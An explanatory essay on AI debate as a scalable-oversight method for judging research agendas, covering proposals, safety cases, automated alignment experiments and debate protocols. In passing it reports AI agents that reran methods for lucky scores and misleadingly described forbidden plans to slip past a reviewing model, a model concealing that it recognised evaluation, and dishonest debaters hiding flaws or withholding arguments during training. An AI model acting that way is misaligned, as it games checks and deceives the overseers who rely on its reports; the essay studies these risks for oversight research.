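# AI debate as a way to judge research directions and strategic decisions

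## What a debate about a research direction would look like

In AI safety, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, or one attacks the other's answer, and a judge decides between them. The judge is a human or a weaker AI model, and may know far less about the question than the debaters do. Debate is meant to address a weakness in how developers train language models. They rely partly on people's ratings of the models' outputs, and these ratings are of little use when the rater cannot tell a good output from one that only looks good. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments, which a reader cannot usefully rate without understanding the science. Debate is one method of scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot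 fully check.

Researchers usually test debate on questions whose answers they already know. But laboratories and funders often want help choosing a research direction, meaning what to investigate next, whether in a single project or across a whole field. It may take years to learn whether the choice was a good one, and they may never find out.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two agents. Both see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as to favour whichever agent said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to raise its chance of winning. Both agents can be copies of one model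 that trains by playing against itself, as Go programs do.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans his way. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange follows a single line of argument until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, so the judge never hears a full list of the merits of either place. Irving and colleagues thought one line could be enough because strong opponents pick the points that matter most, which makes the points they choose evidence about all the arguments they leave out. The researchers proved a version of this, assuming an idealised judge and perfect play.

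"AI safety via debate" makes the central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and the method depends on it. If the claim holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly, because an opponent will expose anything false. The paper treats this as an empirical matter that might hold in some settings but not others.

Two details of the proposal bear directly on research choices. First, the debaters may show the judge parts of a document or image that is too large to take in whole, and the judge has to be able to trust those parts. Irving and colleagues remarked that there is no use in debating a coin flip if nobody reveals the coin. Second, a debater may answer that the question cannot be settled. The judge should reward that answer when the debater successfully argues that ignorance is justified, but debate would be useless if that answer always won.

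### Consultancy

Experimenters need a comparison without an opponent to find out whether the opponent contributes anything. The usual choice is consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one expert. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used it as a baseline. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a short story that only the experts had read. In a debate, two experts defended one answer each. In a consultancy, the single expert had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. The consultant got twice the word limit so that the judge saw as much argument per round as in a debate. In both setups, the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop.

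Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which a system knows more than its rater and is rewarded for sounding right. The consultant is right only half the time, and a real assistant may be right much more often, so debate could beat consultancy without beating the assistant. For research choices, the equivalent of consultancy is an AI system that recommends an agenda and argues for it while nobody argues for an alternative.

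The experiment also assigned the sides, whereas the 2018 rules of Irving and colleagues let the agents choose their answers, and even agree. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the same line of work, defended assigned sides by comparing debate to a criminal trial, where the court wants to hear both sides because everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. A debate over two research agendas would probably need assigned sides too, if only to give each agenda an advocate.

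### Four things a debate might judge

Factual claims are the simplest to debate. For example, if the debate is about what a character did in a story, a debater can quote the passage that settles it.

To evaluate a finished piece of research, the judge also has to decide whether the results are right and whether the conclusions follow. Irving and colleagues imagined a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. One debater names a lemma as the first mistake, the other defends it, and they narrow the dispute until the judge needs to check only a single inference. This works when the error is in a specific step, but it is less clear how it would work when the objection is that an experiment is sound but irrelevant.

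A research proposal that nobody has carried out has no results to inspect. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, therefore scores the models against experienced researchers' preferences on 92 pairs of proposals. Those researchers disagreed with one another, sometimes over how well a technique would work and sometimes because one of them had misread the text.

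A strategy for a field or an organisation is a bet on many projects, most of which nobody has designed yet. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes one such decision at the AI company Anthropic. Its interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, had long aimed for a full account of their mechanisms. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

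Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, define terms that help explain why the later cases are difficult. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about it. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. They reliably recognise buses in photographs, for example, though hardly anyone could write down the rule for doing so. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the historical example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis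 and colleagues also class steering a body of research, which includes dividing resources between directions, as hard to supervise.

The difference affects how one might repair a debate. Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several judges could do better than one judge. Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but it would not have helped a panel of physicists in 1870 decide whether the aether existed, because most of them would have wrongly voted that it did.

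Such decisions call for research taste, the ability to tell in advance which research directions will prove worthwhile. A supervisor exercises it when they steer a student away from a project that would have stalled, before there are any results to go on. Many researchers use the term more broadly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also counts designing experiments and interpreting their results, and its benchmark measures only those experimental skills, with the problem fixed beforehand. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) is closer to the narrow sense. A model is shown an existing piece of research and picks which direction to pursue next, and its pick is compared with the one the original researchers recommended.

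### One team-year

Suppose a laboratory has one team free for one year. The team could work on interpretability or build tests for deception, in which researchers put a model in situations where it would benefit from deceiving someone and record what it does. One AI debater argues for each option, and the head of research judges. The exchange is imaginary, but the publications the debaters cite are real.

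The debater for interpretability opens by citing *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool turned up cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The debater argues that a deception test is worth little if the model recognises it as a test.

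The debater for testing replies that the tool's training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, so the team might spend its year reading explanations that sound plausible but may be wrong. It adds that the field has adopted more modest goals. Lindsey's team has moved away from seeking full understanding, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that their team at Google DeepMind had dropped ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of more directly useful problems. The debater also argues that tests would produce results on the laboratory's current model within weeks.

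The debater for interpretability answers that both teams still do interpretability, and that the testers are the ones who have lost faith in their own method. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* moved evaluations for scheming, the covert pursuit of hidden aims, to second place on the organisation's agenda, on the grounds that they cannot show what the next generation of models will do. The debater for testing closes by pointing out that the laboratory will release a model this year. The urgent question, this debater argues, is whether that model deceives people, and a method that becomes useful on later models will come too late to answer it.

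The head of research could check much of this the same afternoon. The paper contains both the finding about Claude Opus 4.6 and the admission about faithfulness, which appears next to evidence that the explanations grew more informative during training and that independent methods corroborated the audit findings. The debater reported the Apollo update accurately but left out that Apollo's new first priority is studying how trends in training shape models' behaviour. That is neither of the options under debate, so the citation supports interpretability less than the debater implied. An opponent should catch this kind of selective quotation, and checking it takes no special expertise.

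Other claims can only be settled by an experiment, such as the claim that the tool would catch deceptions that the proposed tests miss. The team could train a model to conceal a known aim, give one group of investigators the tool and another group only the tests, and compare what they find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the tool outperformed the baselines. That is evidence for the tool, but it doesn't show how the tool compares with this laboratory's tests, which have yet to be written. More debate would not settle that, but the team might be able to run the experiment in a few weeks.

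Other claims in the debate are forecasts, such as the promise of results within weeks and the assumption that a single team can make an interpretability tool dependable in a year. The worry about future models is also a forecast, but some data supports it. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge can confirm both reports, but nobody can look up how far the trend will continue or whether it will spoil deception tests. At the end of the year, the laboratory will have seen the results of only the option it chose.

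The closing argument, about urgency, differs from the earlier ones because two people who agreed on every fact and forecast could still disagree about it. They would have to weigh catching deception in this year's model against being able to recognise it in later ones. A company about to release a product and a foundation with a twenty-year horizon might hear the same exchange and reasonably reach opposite verdicts. *Empirical Progress on Debate* raises a related problem. When an AI system should do what a particular person wants, debaters have to understand that person's values to know which arguments are relevant. Because values differ, no single debater can serve everyone.

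Bowman would have the judge stay at 50–50 unless a debater has given fully satisfactory evidence. Many debates would then go unresolved, which Bowman accepts so that the rest are resolved correctly. This is sensible for questions of fact, which can be left unanswered. The team-year debate should probably end undecided by that standard, but the team will still spend the year on something.

### Advice or training reward

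How much harm a wrong verdict does depends heavily on how the verdict is used. One use is as advice. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the original proposal as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI systems, and the head of research in the example uses debate this way. They can discount the verdict, ask colleagues, or order the small experiment before committing the year. If they follow bad advice, the laboratory loses a team-year. The debate may be useful even when the verdict is not, because it turned up the rest of the Apollo update.

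The other use of debate is training, which was the main purpose of the 2018 proposal. The judge's verdict is used as a reward that changes how the debaters behave afterwards. In Bowman's example, a judge who is 75% confident in answer A gives debater A a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. Michael and colleagues, whose debaters were people, scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. At 75%, the favoured debater scores about −0.42 and the other −2; at 50–50, both score −1.

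Neither calculation uses the correct answer. The judge's own score in that experiment was based on it, as the logarithm of the probability the judge had placed on the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. The judges learned the right answer after every debate, which gave them a chance to correct their habits. When a debate over the team-year ends, no one knows the right answer, so the judge can't be scored, but the debaters still can. A developer could therefore train models on thousands of debates about research directions without anyone learning whether the judges had chosen well, and the models would get better at whatever those judges found persuasive.

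A judge's habits also spread further when debate is used to train a model than when it is used only for advice. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues proposed training a second model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. If the human judges favoured projects with quick results, for example, that preference would carry over into every debate the model judged. After training, the debate itself becomes optional. The model can state its answer without one, and the head of research would then see a recommendation with no opposing case beside it. The stakes are highest in automated alignment research, where AI systems do most of the research on making AI systems safe and well-intentioned, because a model that had absorbed the judges' preference would also be writing the next round of proposals.

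## Published plans: debate as the evaluation step in automated alignment research

Since at least 2022, researchers at leading AI laboratories have planned to automate much of alignment research, with people increasingly acting as judges. Several published plans mention debate as a way to help those judges. None describes a laboratory that has used debate to choose its research agenda. A 2026 experiment at Anthropic used benchmark scores to judge the work of automated alignment researchers.

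### OpenAI's plans, 2022–2023

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set out a plan to train models on human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models, and train models to do alignment research. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who wrote the plan, expected human researchers to spend more and more of their time reviewing the models' research instead of producing their own. They thought this would work because they considered evaluating alignment research much easier than producing it, especially with AI assistance.

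They wanted to use debate as one technique for that assistance, but focused mainly on recursive reward modelling, in which they trained models to help people evaluate tasks too difficult to judge unaided. In one experiment, a model wrote critical comments on summaries. People who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average, even in summaries that other people had written to be plausible but wrong. That is good evidence that criticism helps a judge who can check it against a source text, but a judge has no such text to check a claim that a research agenda will stall in two years.

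Leike restated the case several times. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), he stressed that the goal was modest, since the system only had to make more progress on alignment than people could. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he again said that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a programme based on this idea, with a four-year deadline and 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run a very large number of copies. Scalable oversight would provide the training reward for tasks that people find hard to judge. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

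In a footnote, Leike and his co-author Ilya Sutskever wrote that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that they had solved it. This is a reasonable demand of human scientists, but it is riskier when the researchers are AI systems whose training rewards them for convincing people, because the experts then agree partly as a result of that training.

### Which research people can check

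In April 2025, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* by Carlsmith looked more closely at the claim that people can evaluate this work. Carlsmith borrowed Leike's term "minimum viable product", which in business means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. For alignment, it means AI systems that can safely do everything the best human alignment researchers do. Carlsmith argued that building such systems is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so if people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could also build these systems, and would then have much faster help with the rest of the work.

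He distinguished two ways of evaluating research. Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself, and process-focused evaluation examines whoever or whatever produced it. Most judgements use both. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't invent anything so consistent. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Reviewers usually have good reason to think a colleague was trying to get a paper right. They have less reason to think this about an AI system, so they need to check its work more thoroughly.

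Debate is mainly a way to strengthen output-focused evaluation. Carlsmith was unsure how far it could go, and doubted that a large team of online gig workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even after listening to AI systems debate it. But he pointed out that the first automated researchers only need to match top human experts, and experts judging their equals are in a better position than gig workers judging string theory.

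Process-focused evaluation might cover some of what debate can't. Researchers could train a model on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones they can still mark, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems nobody can mark. This method fails if the model deliberately misleads its testers, so Carlsmith made detecting such behaviour a priority.

He then sorted research by how people check it. In some work, they mainly check whether a number improved. In what he called normal science, experiments and mathematics constrain the answers, but people still have to interpret the results. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and can't look up the answer afterwards. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism, which he thinks humanity has a fairly weak record of judging.

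The category depends on what checks are available when someone has to judge the work, so a new concept can still be normal science. Einstein's relativity, for example, was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith classed research agendas and overall strategies as conceptual, and thought conceptual work could help decide which empirical projects to prioritise. The choice between interpretability and deception tests is therefore largely conceptual, even though both teams would spend their year running experiments.

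Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Carlsmith noted that this makes it unclear whose standards an automated researcher should meet.

A laboratory doesn't have to hand everything over to AI systems at once. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses trusting AI systems fully on some tasks while continuing to control or distrust them on others, and predicts that this will matter well before anyone defers to them completely. A laboratory could let AI systems write and run its experiments while people kept control of the agenda, though this wouldn't make people better at choosing research directions.

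### An AI adviser on research directions

In 2025, the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a more detailed plan for debate. The plan sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a given system is safe enough to use in a given setting. It covers an AI company that uses one model in two forms to help with its own research. The first, called the oracle, talks with developers and helps them brainstorm, prioritise and design research directions. It can't run code, and the company monitors its conversations. The second is an agent in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, it spends about 12 hours on work that would take a person one or two weeks, and it sends back something like a research paper.

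The company trains the model through debate and continues this training while the model is in use. Debaters argue about whether the oracle's answers are true and whether each step the agent takes is the right one for its research question. For a stricter check on the final paper, the company trains another version of the model to debate whether the paper contains untrue claims and whether it is informative. The company uses the paper only if it passes every one of several debates.

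The safety argument depends on these assumptions:

- The debaters try all the strategies that would earn a high reward. A model might avoid a good argument during training so that training never reinforces it, and the team did not yet know how to rule this out.
- A dishonest debater can't win with an argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find. The team hoped a new form of debate would ensure this, provided that small changes in the probabilities fed into the argument don't upset its conclusion.
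- The human judges, or the models that imitate them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that come up.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low once the model is in use.
- The setting is low-stakes, so a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage.

UK AISI did not think anyone could make a strong case on this basis yet, though it hoped that better techniques would change that.

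The assumption about human judges is especially doubtful for research directions. UK AISI restricted its sketch to questions where it expected people to be less systematically biased, and excluded questions that involve value judgements. Many choices between research agendas would not meet both conditions. For example, the dispute over how to spend a team-year ended in a disagreement about whether this year's model or later ones mattered more.

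A low error rate may also protect a laboratory less than it appears to, because some errors matter much more than others. If the oracle answers 1,000 questions in a year and gets 1% of them wrong, ten answers are wrong. Nine might be about minor details, but if the tenth is about the research agenda, the laboratory could spend the year on the wrong problem. UK AISI recognised that the oracle needs its own safety argument, which would have to address misleading advice, manipulation of researchers, and researchers losing their skills through overreliance, but the sketch develops a safety argument only for the agent.

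### Errors without sabotage

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues, from the same institute, argued that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. They considered a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps show that the next is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own aims. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory could release a dangerous model believing it is safe.

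Bowkis and colleagues gave five reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training on human approval teaches models to avoid the mistakes that people notice, which leaves the ones people miss. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. AI systems that share training data and parameters are likely to share errors. AI systems also produce so much research that people may struggle to see how the results depend on one another. Finally, some solutions may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

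Debate would probably help with some of these problems. An opponent can read far more papers than a person, and it might recognise a mistake that is typical of AI systems. But two debaters copied from one model may overlook the same error. Training the debaters on the judge's verdicts would also bring back the pressure to please reviewers.

Bowkis and colleagues had two objections to existing forms of debate and similar methods. The first is that these methods break a hard question into smaller ones, but some of those still call for judgement. A judge might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately altered model reveals about the real one, and experts may disagree. Breaking up the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, though nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research. The second objection is that existing methods have no good way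 to combine correlated evidence. The criticism is more telling because Geoffrey Irving, who led the 2018 paper that proposed debate, co-wrote it.

Bowkis and colleagues split the hard-to-supervise task of steering a body of research into judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and judging whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Debate is better suited to the first. Two debaters can argue well about interpretability and deception tests, and the judge can pick the better direction. But neither debater gains by raising a third problem that the whole field has neglected, so it may go unmentioned.

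This task also becomes a larger part of people's work as automation advances. Bowkis and colleagues described an early stage in which people choose the targets and AI agents do fairly open-ended work towards them. Later, the agents propose whole new approaches, and people act more like a funding body, reviewing results and dividing up resources. By then, people have handed over most of the work they could do well, but they still have to make judgements they are bad at.

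### How far automation had gone by late 2026

AI systems can already do useful alignment research when a benchmark can judge it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten faults to fix in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed and tried training methods, and shared their results. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved on the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

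The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas, and gave each of them up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the people had worked on. The comparison favours the agents, because their best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts and the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this and did not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

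Another of their experiments suggests that agents may not need human help to work out how to reach a target, but it leaves open whether they have the research taste to choose the target. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. A "direction" here meant a method for improving a given set of scores. People had already decided which ten faults mattered and which benchmarks would measure them.

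The agents also tended to follow the existing literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach. This did little harm when the aim was a higher score, and Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of ideas and the agents' success. The lack of variety would matter more if such agents were proposing agendas for a field, where breadth is part of the goal.

Even these well-measured tasks had measurement gaps. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their test could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points on a single benchmark. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, but every method still passed the test.

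Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents reran the same method to try for a luckier score, but eight described a forbidden plan misleadingly to try to get it past the AI model that reviewed proposals. None of those eight reached the top three for its fault. The reviewing model could compare each description with the agent's code, and a benchmark then scored the result, but a judge of research agendas would have neither check.

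Chen and colleagues ran one test closer to what a laboratory would need. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, from before most of its alignment training. People again chose the faults to fix. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

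Developers expect to automate the choice of research questions too. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was aiming to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that could set its own questions and run experiments with less human supervision. In an aggressive scenario from the researcher David Demitri Africa, human researchers would be managing mostly or entirely AI systems by mid-2027.

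### Can experiments improve the judging?

Carlsmith proposed an answer to worries like those of Bowkis and colleagues a year before they published. He suggested automating empirical alignment research first, because people can check it, and then using a lot of it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. Automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on debate, such as having one AI system argue for a true answer and another for a false one to see which rules lead an uninformed judge to the truth. They could slip subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether debate helps people find them. They could also ask physicists who don't know string theory to use AI systems to reproduce recent results that the systems had never seen.

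The work of Chen and colleagues supports the first half of this answer, since their agents made progress on problems with good measurements. It offers less support for the second half, because they chose those problems partly for their measurable success and contrasted them with hard-to-supervise tasks such as scalable oversight. Improving debate may therefore be one of the harder jobs to automate, though the experiments Carlsmith described would make parts of it measurable.

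The results are also hard to carry over to real agendas. Bowkis and colleagues pointed out that researchers can't directly measure how well a skill transfers to a task if they can't evaluate performance on that task. Researchers can only plant mistakes they know how to plant, whereas the dangerous mistakes in a research agenda may be those that a whole field shares. Finished projects provide real outcomes, but only for the directions that somebody pursued. Carlsmith suggested simulated societies as another source of known answers, where researchers could try both options and compare them. They would then have to decide how closely the simulation resembled the world, which is another conceptual judgement.

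The experiments are still worth running because a failure would be informative. If debate doesn't help judges find planted mistakes in a philosophical argument, a lab has little reason to rely on it for choosing a research agenda. Success would be weaker evidence in debate's favor, and its strength would depend on how closely the test resembled the real decision.

Bowkis and colleagues proposed a similar programme and a way to help people keep up with the research they have to judge. An AI agent would regularly condense a large body of research into a few new studies that convey as much of the field's findings as possible. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and its accuracy would measure how good the condensed version was. An AI system may learn more from the studies than a person can, so a laboratory could give its human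 reviewers the same prediction test before asking them to judge a debate about what the field should do next.

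## Theory: what debate guarantees, and what research choices lack

Several theorems show that a limited judge can reach correct answers by listening to much more capable debaters. The proofs model the human judge mathematically and assume that a claim breaks into parts in a particular way. Those assumptions are reasonable for much of mathematics and software, but they are much harder to satisfy for a claim such as "agenda A is the better use of the next year".

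### Perfect debaters and a limited judge

Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI system, Alice, offers a solution x, H only has to check it, and can then answer the questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If a second system, Bob, can reply with y, Alice wins when she has an x that H accepts whatever y Bob gives. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where q is the question, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all".

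Each additional turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. Nobody could test every candidate, but Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts is wrong too. Bob says which, they split that half again, and after 100 rounds they are arguing about a single number. H only has to check that the two counts add up in each round and then test that last number.

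Irving and colleagues called these results analogies and did not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. The proof also assumes that Bob always knows which half Alice got wrong, no matter how much computation that takes.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano (2020) found in *Debate update* that this matters in practice. When people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

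Their simplest example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't find its factors. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false. But to say which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

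Barnes and Christiano also gave a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of the two is false, and the debater need not know which. Ten rounds of splitting every claim this way produce 1,024 claims, one of which is false. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

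An honest argument can look much the same to the judge, because it may also have many steps that all have to hold, and its opponent can also say that there is probably a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with bounded debaters the guarantee shrinks from PSPACE to a class called MA, which roughly means that the debaters must be able to write out a full proof for the judge to check.

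Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that this written argument can be too long to produce even when the AI system's own computation is short.

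### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed what the opponent has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true, and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She breaks that part down too, and earns a reward if Bob's next probabilities show that she was right about the direction of his error. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

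This defeats the trick with the ranges. If there are 100 ranges and nobody knows which one contains the smaller factor, Bob can give each a 1% chance. Alice can't exploit this, because she doesn't know where his estimate is wrong either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low with computing power comparable to hers.

The same tactic would defeat an honest Alice whose argument had 100 steps that all had to be right. The protocol therefore helps her only if her argument is stable. Suppose each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, however the errors are related. A chain of ten necessary steps has ρ = 10, so a 5% chance of error in each step could mean a 50% chance of error in the conclusion. If the conclusion instead rests on a majority of studies,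 and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is about 4, so a 5% chance of error in each study means at most a 20% chance of error in the conclusion.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in the main theorem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in the July 2026 version. They need stability only for the protocol to be useful. If Alice's argument is unstable, an honest Bob can still beat her when she is wrong, but she may also lose when she is right.

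### A protocol that rejects sensitive arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and answers each one. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that part.

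Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, and that a majority is enough. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must fail to support it. Bob can then check one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of catching the false answer, even if he has no idea which papers are bad. If Alice had said that 50 of the 99 papers supported her, a single bad paper could overturn the result, so Bob would have to check all 50, and the protocol lets him reject an argument like that.

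In general, Li and colleagues give each part i a weight tᵢ, so that every set of parts whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. They choose the weights with the smallest possible sum, which is ρ, the same quantity as in the stability condition. Bob picks part i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the argument is d levels deep, he catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 parts at each of three levels, there are 970,299 endpoints, but if ρ is 4, repeating the debate about 190 times gives a 95% chance of catching a false claim.

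The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee covers each individual question, while the older protocol's covered only an average over many, which matters for a laboratory that makes one large decision a year. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask the judge questions and receive answers. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ questions.

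Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the need for a second debater for some problems. This requires either a computation that stays correct when a small fraction of the judge's answers are wrong, or answers that follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is another form of stability, and human judgement is unlikely to meet the second.

| Protocol | Assumption about the judge | Assumption about the parts | What the honest debater must be able to do |
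|---|---|---|---|
| Original game (2018) | A fixed, fast procedure settles the last exchange correctly | Repeated division reaches something the judge can check | Find the best move, with unlimited computation |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2024) | Human answers about single steps are correct | The whole argument is short enough to write out | Carry out a polynomial number of steps |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Human answers at the bottom level are correct | At least one breakdown is stable | As prover, answer every part; as estimator, give reasonable probabilities |
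| Li and colleagues' protocol (2026) | A yes-or-no human answer settles each endpoint | Everyone accepts a simple rule for combining the parts, and the result is not too sensitive | As Alice, answer every part; as Bob, understand the argument's structure |

### Checking the assumptions against a research agenda

Suppose Alice argues that the laboratory should use its free team-year for interpretability. She might break her claim into three parts: the team can make its tool reliable within a year, the tool will catch deceptions that the proposed tests would miss, and catching those deceptions is worth more than the early results the tests would produce.

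The theorems treat the judge's answers as the truth. If the head of research wrongly believes that a year is enough, a perfect debate will reach the conclusion that follows from that mistake. UK AISI's safety case imagines a process, too large to run, that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a human judge about each line of debate. It separates the claim that debate gives the same answers as this process from the claim that the process gives true answers. The theorems help only with the first claim. UK AISI expected random errors by judges to cancel out during training, but not systematic ones.

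Dividing the question further may not remove the need for judgement, as Bowkis and colleagues warned. If Alice supports her second part with an experiment on a model trained to deceive, the judge must still decide how much the experiment reveals about other models. The third part depends to some extent on values.

Combining the parts is also difficult without an agreed rule. In the example with the 99 papers, everyone accepts a majority vote, but there is no accepted rule for weighing a dependable tool in two years against useful test results this month. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that debate can handle many considerations when a simple operation such as addition combines them, but were unsure about other cases. The debaters could argue over the rule itself, but that would give the judge another hard question.

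Stability depends on the kind of agenda. A choice between two nearly equal agendas is unstable, but a mistake there does little harm. Ambitious agendas with many necessary steps are more worrying. If an agenda needs five things to go right and each has a 63% chance, it has about a 10% chance of success. If every estimate is ten percentage points too high, the real chance is 4%, and if every one is ten points too low, it is 21%. An error of that size could easily change whether the agenda is the better choice.

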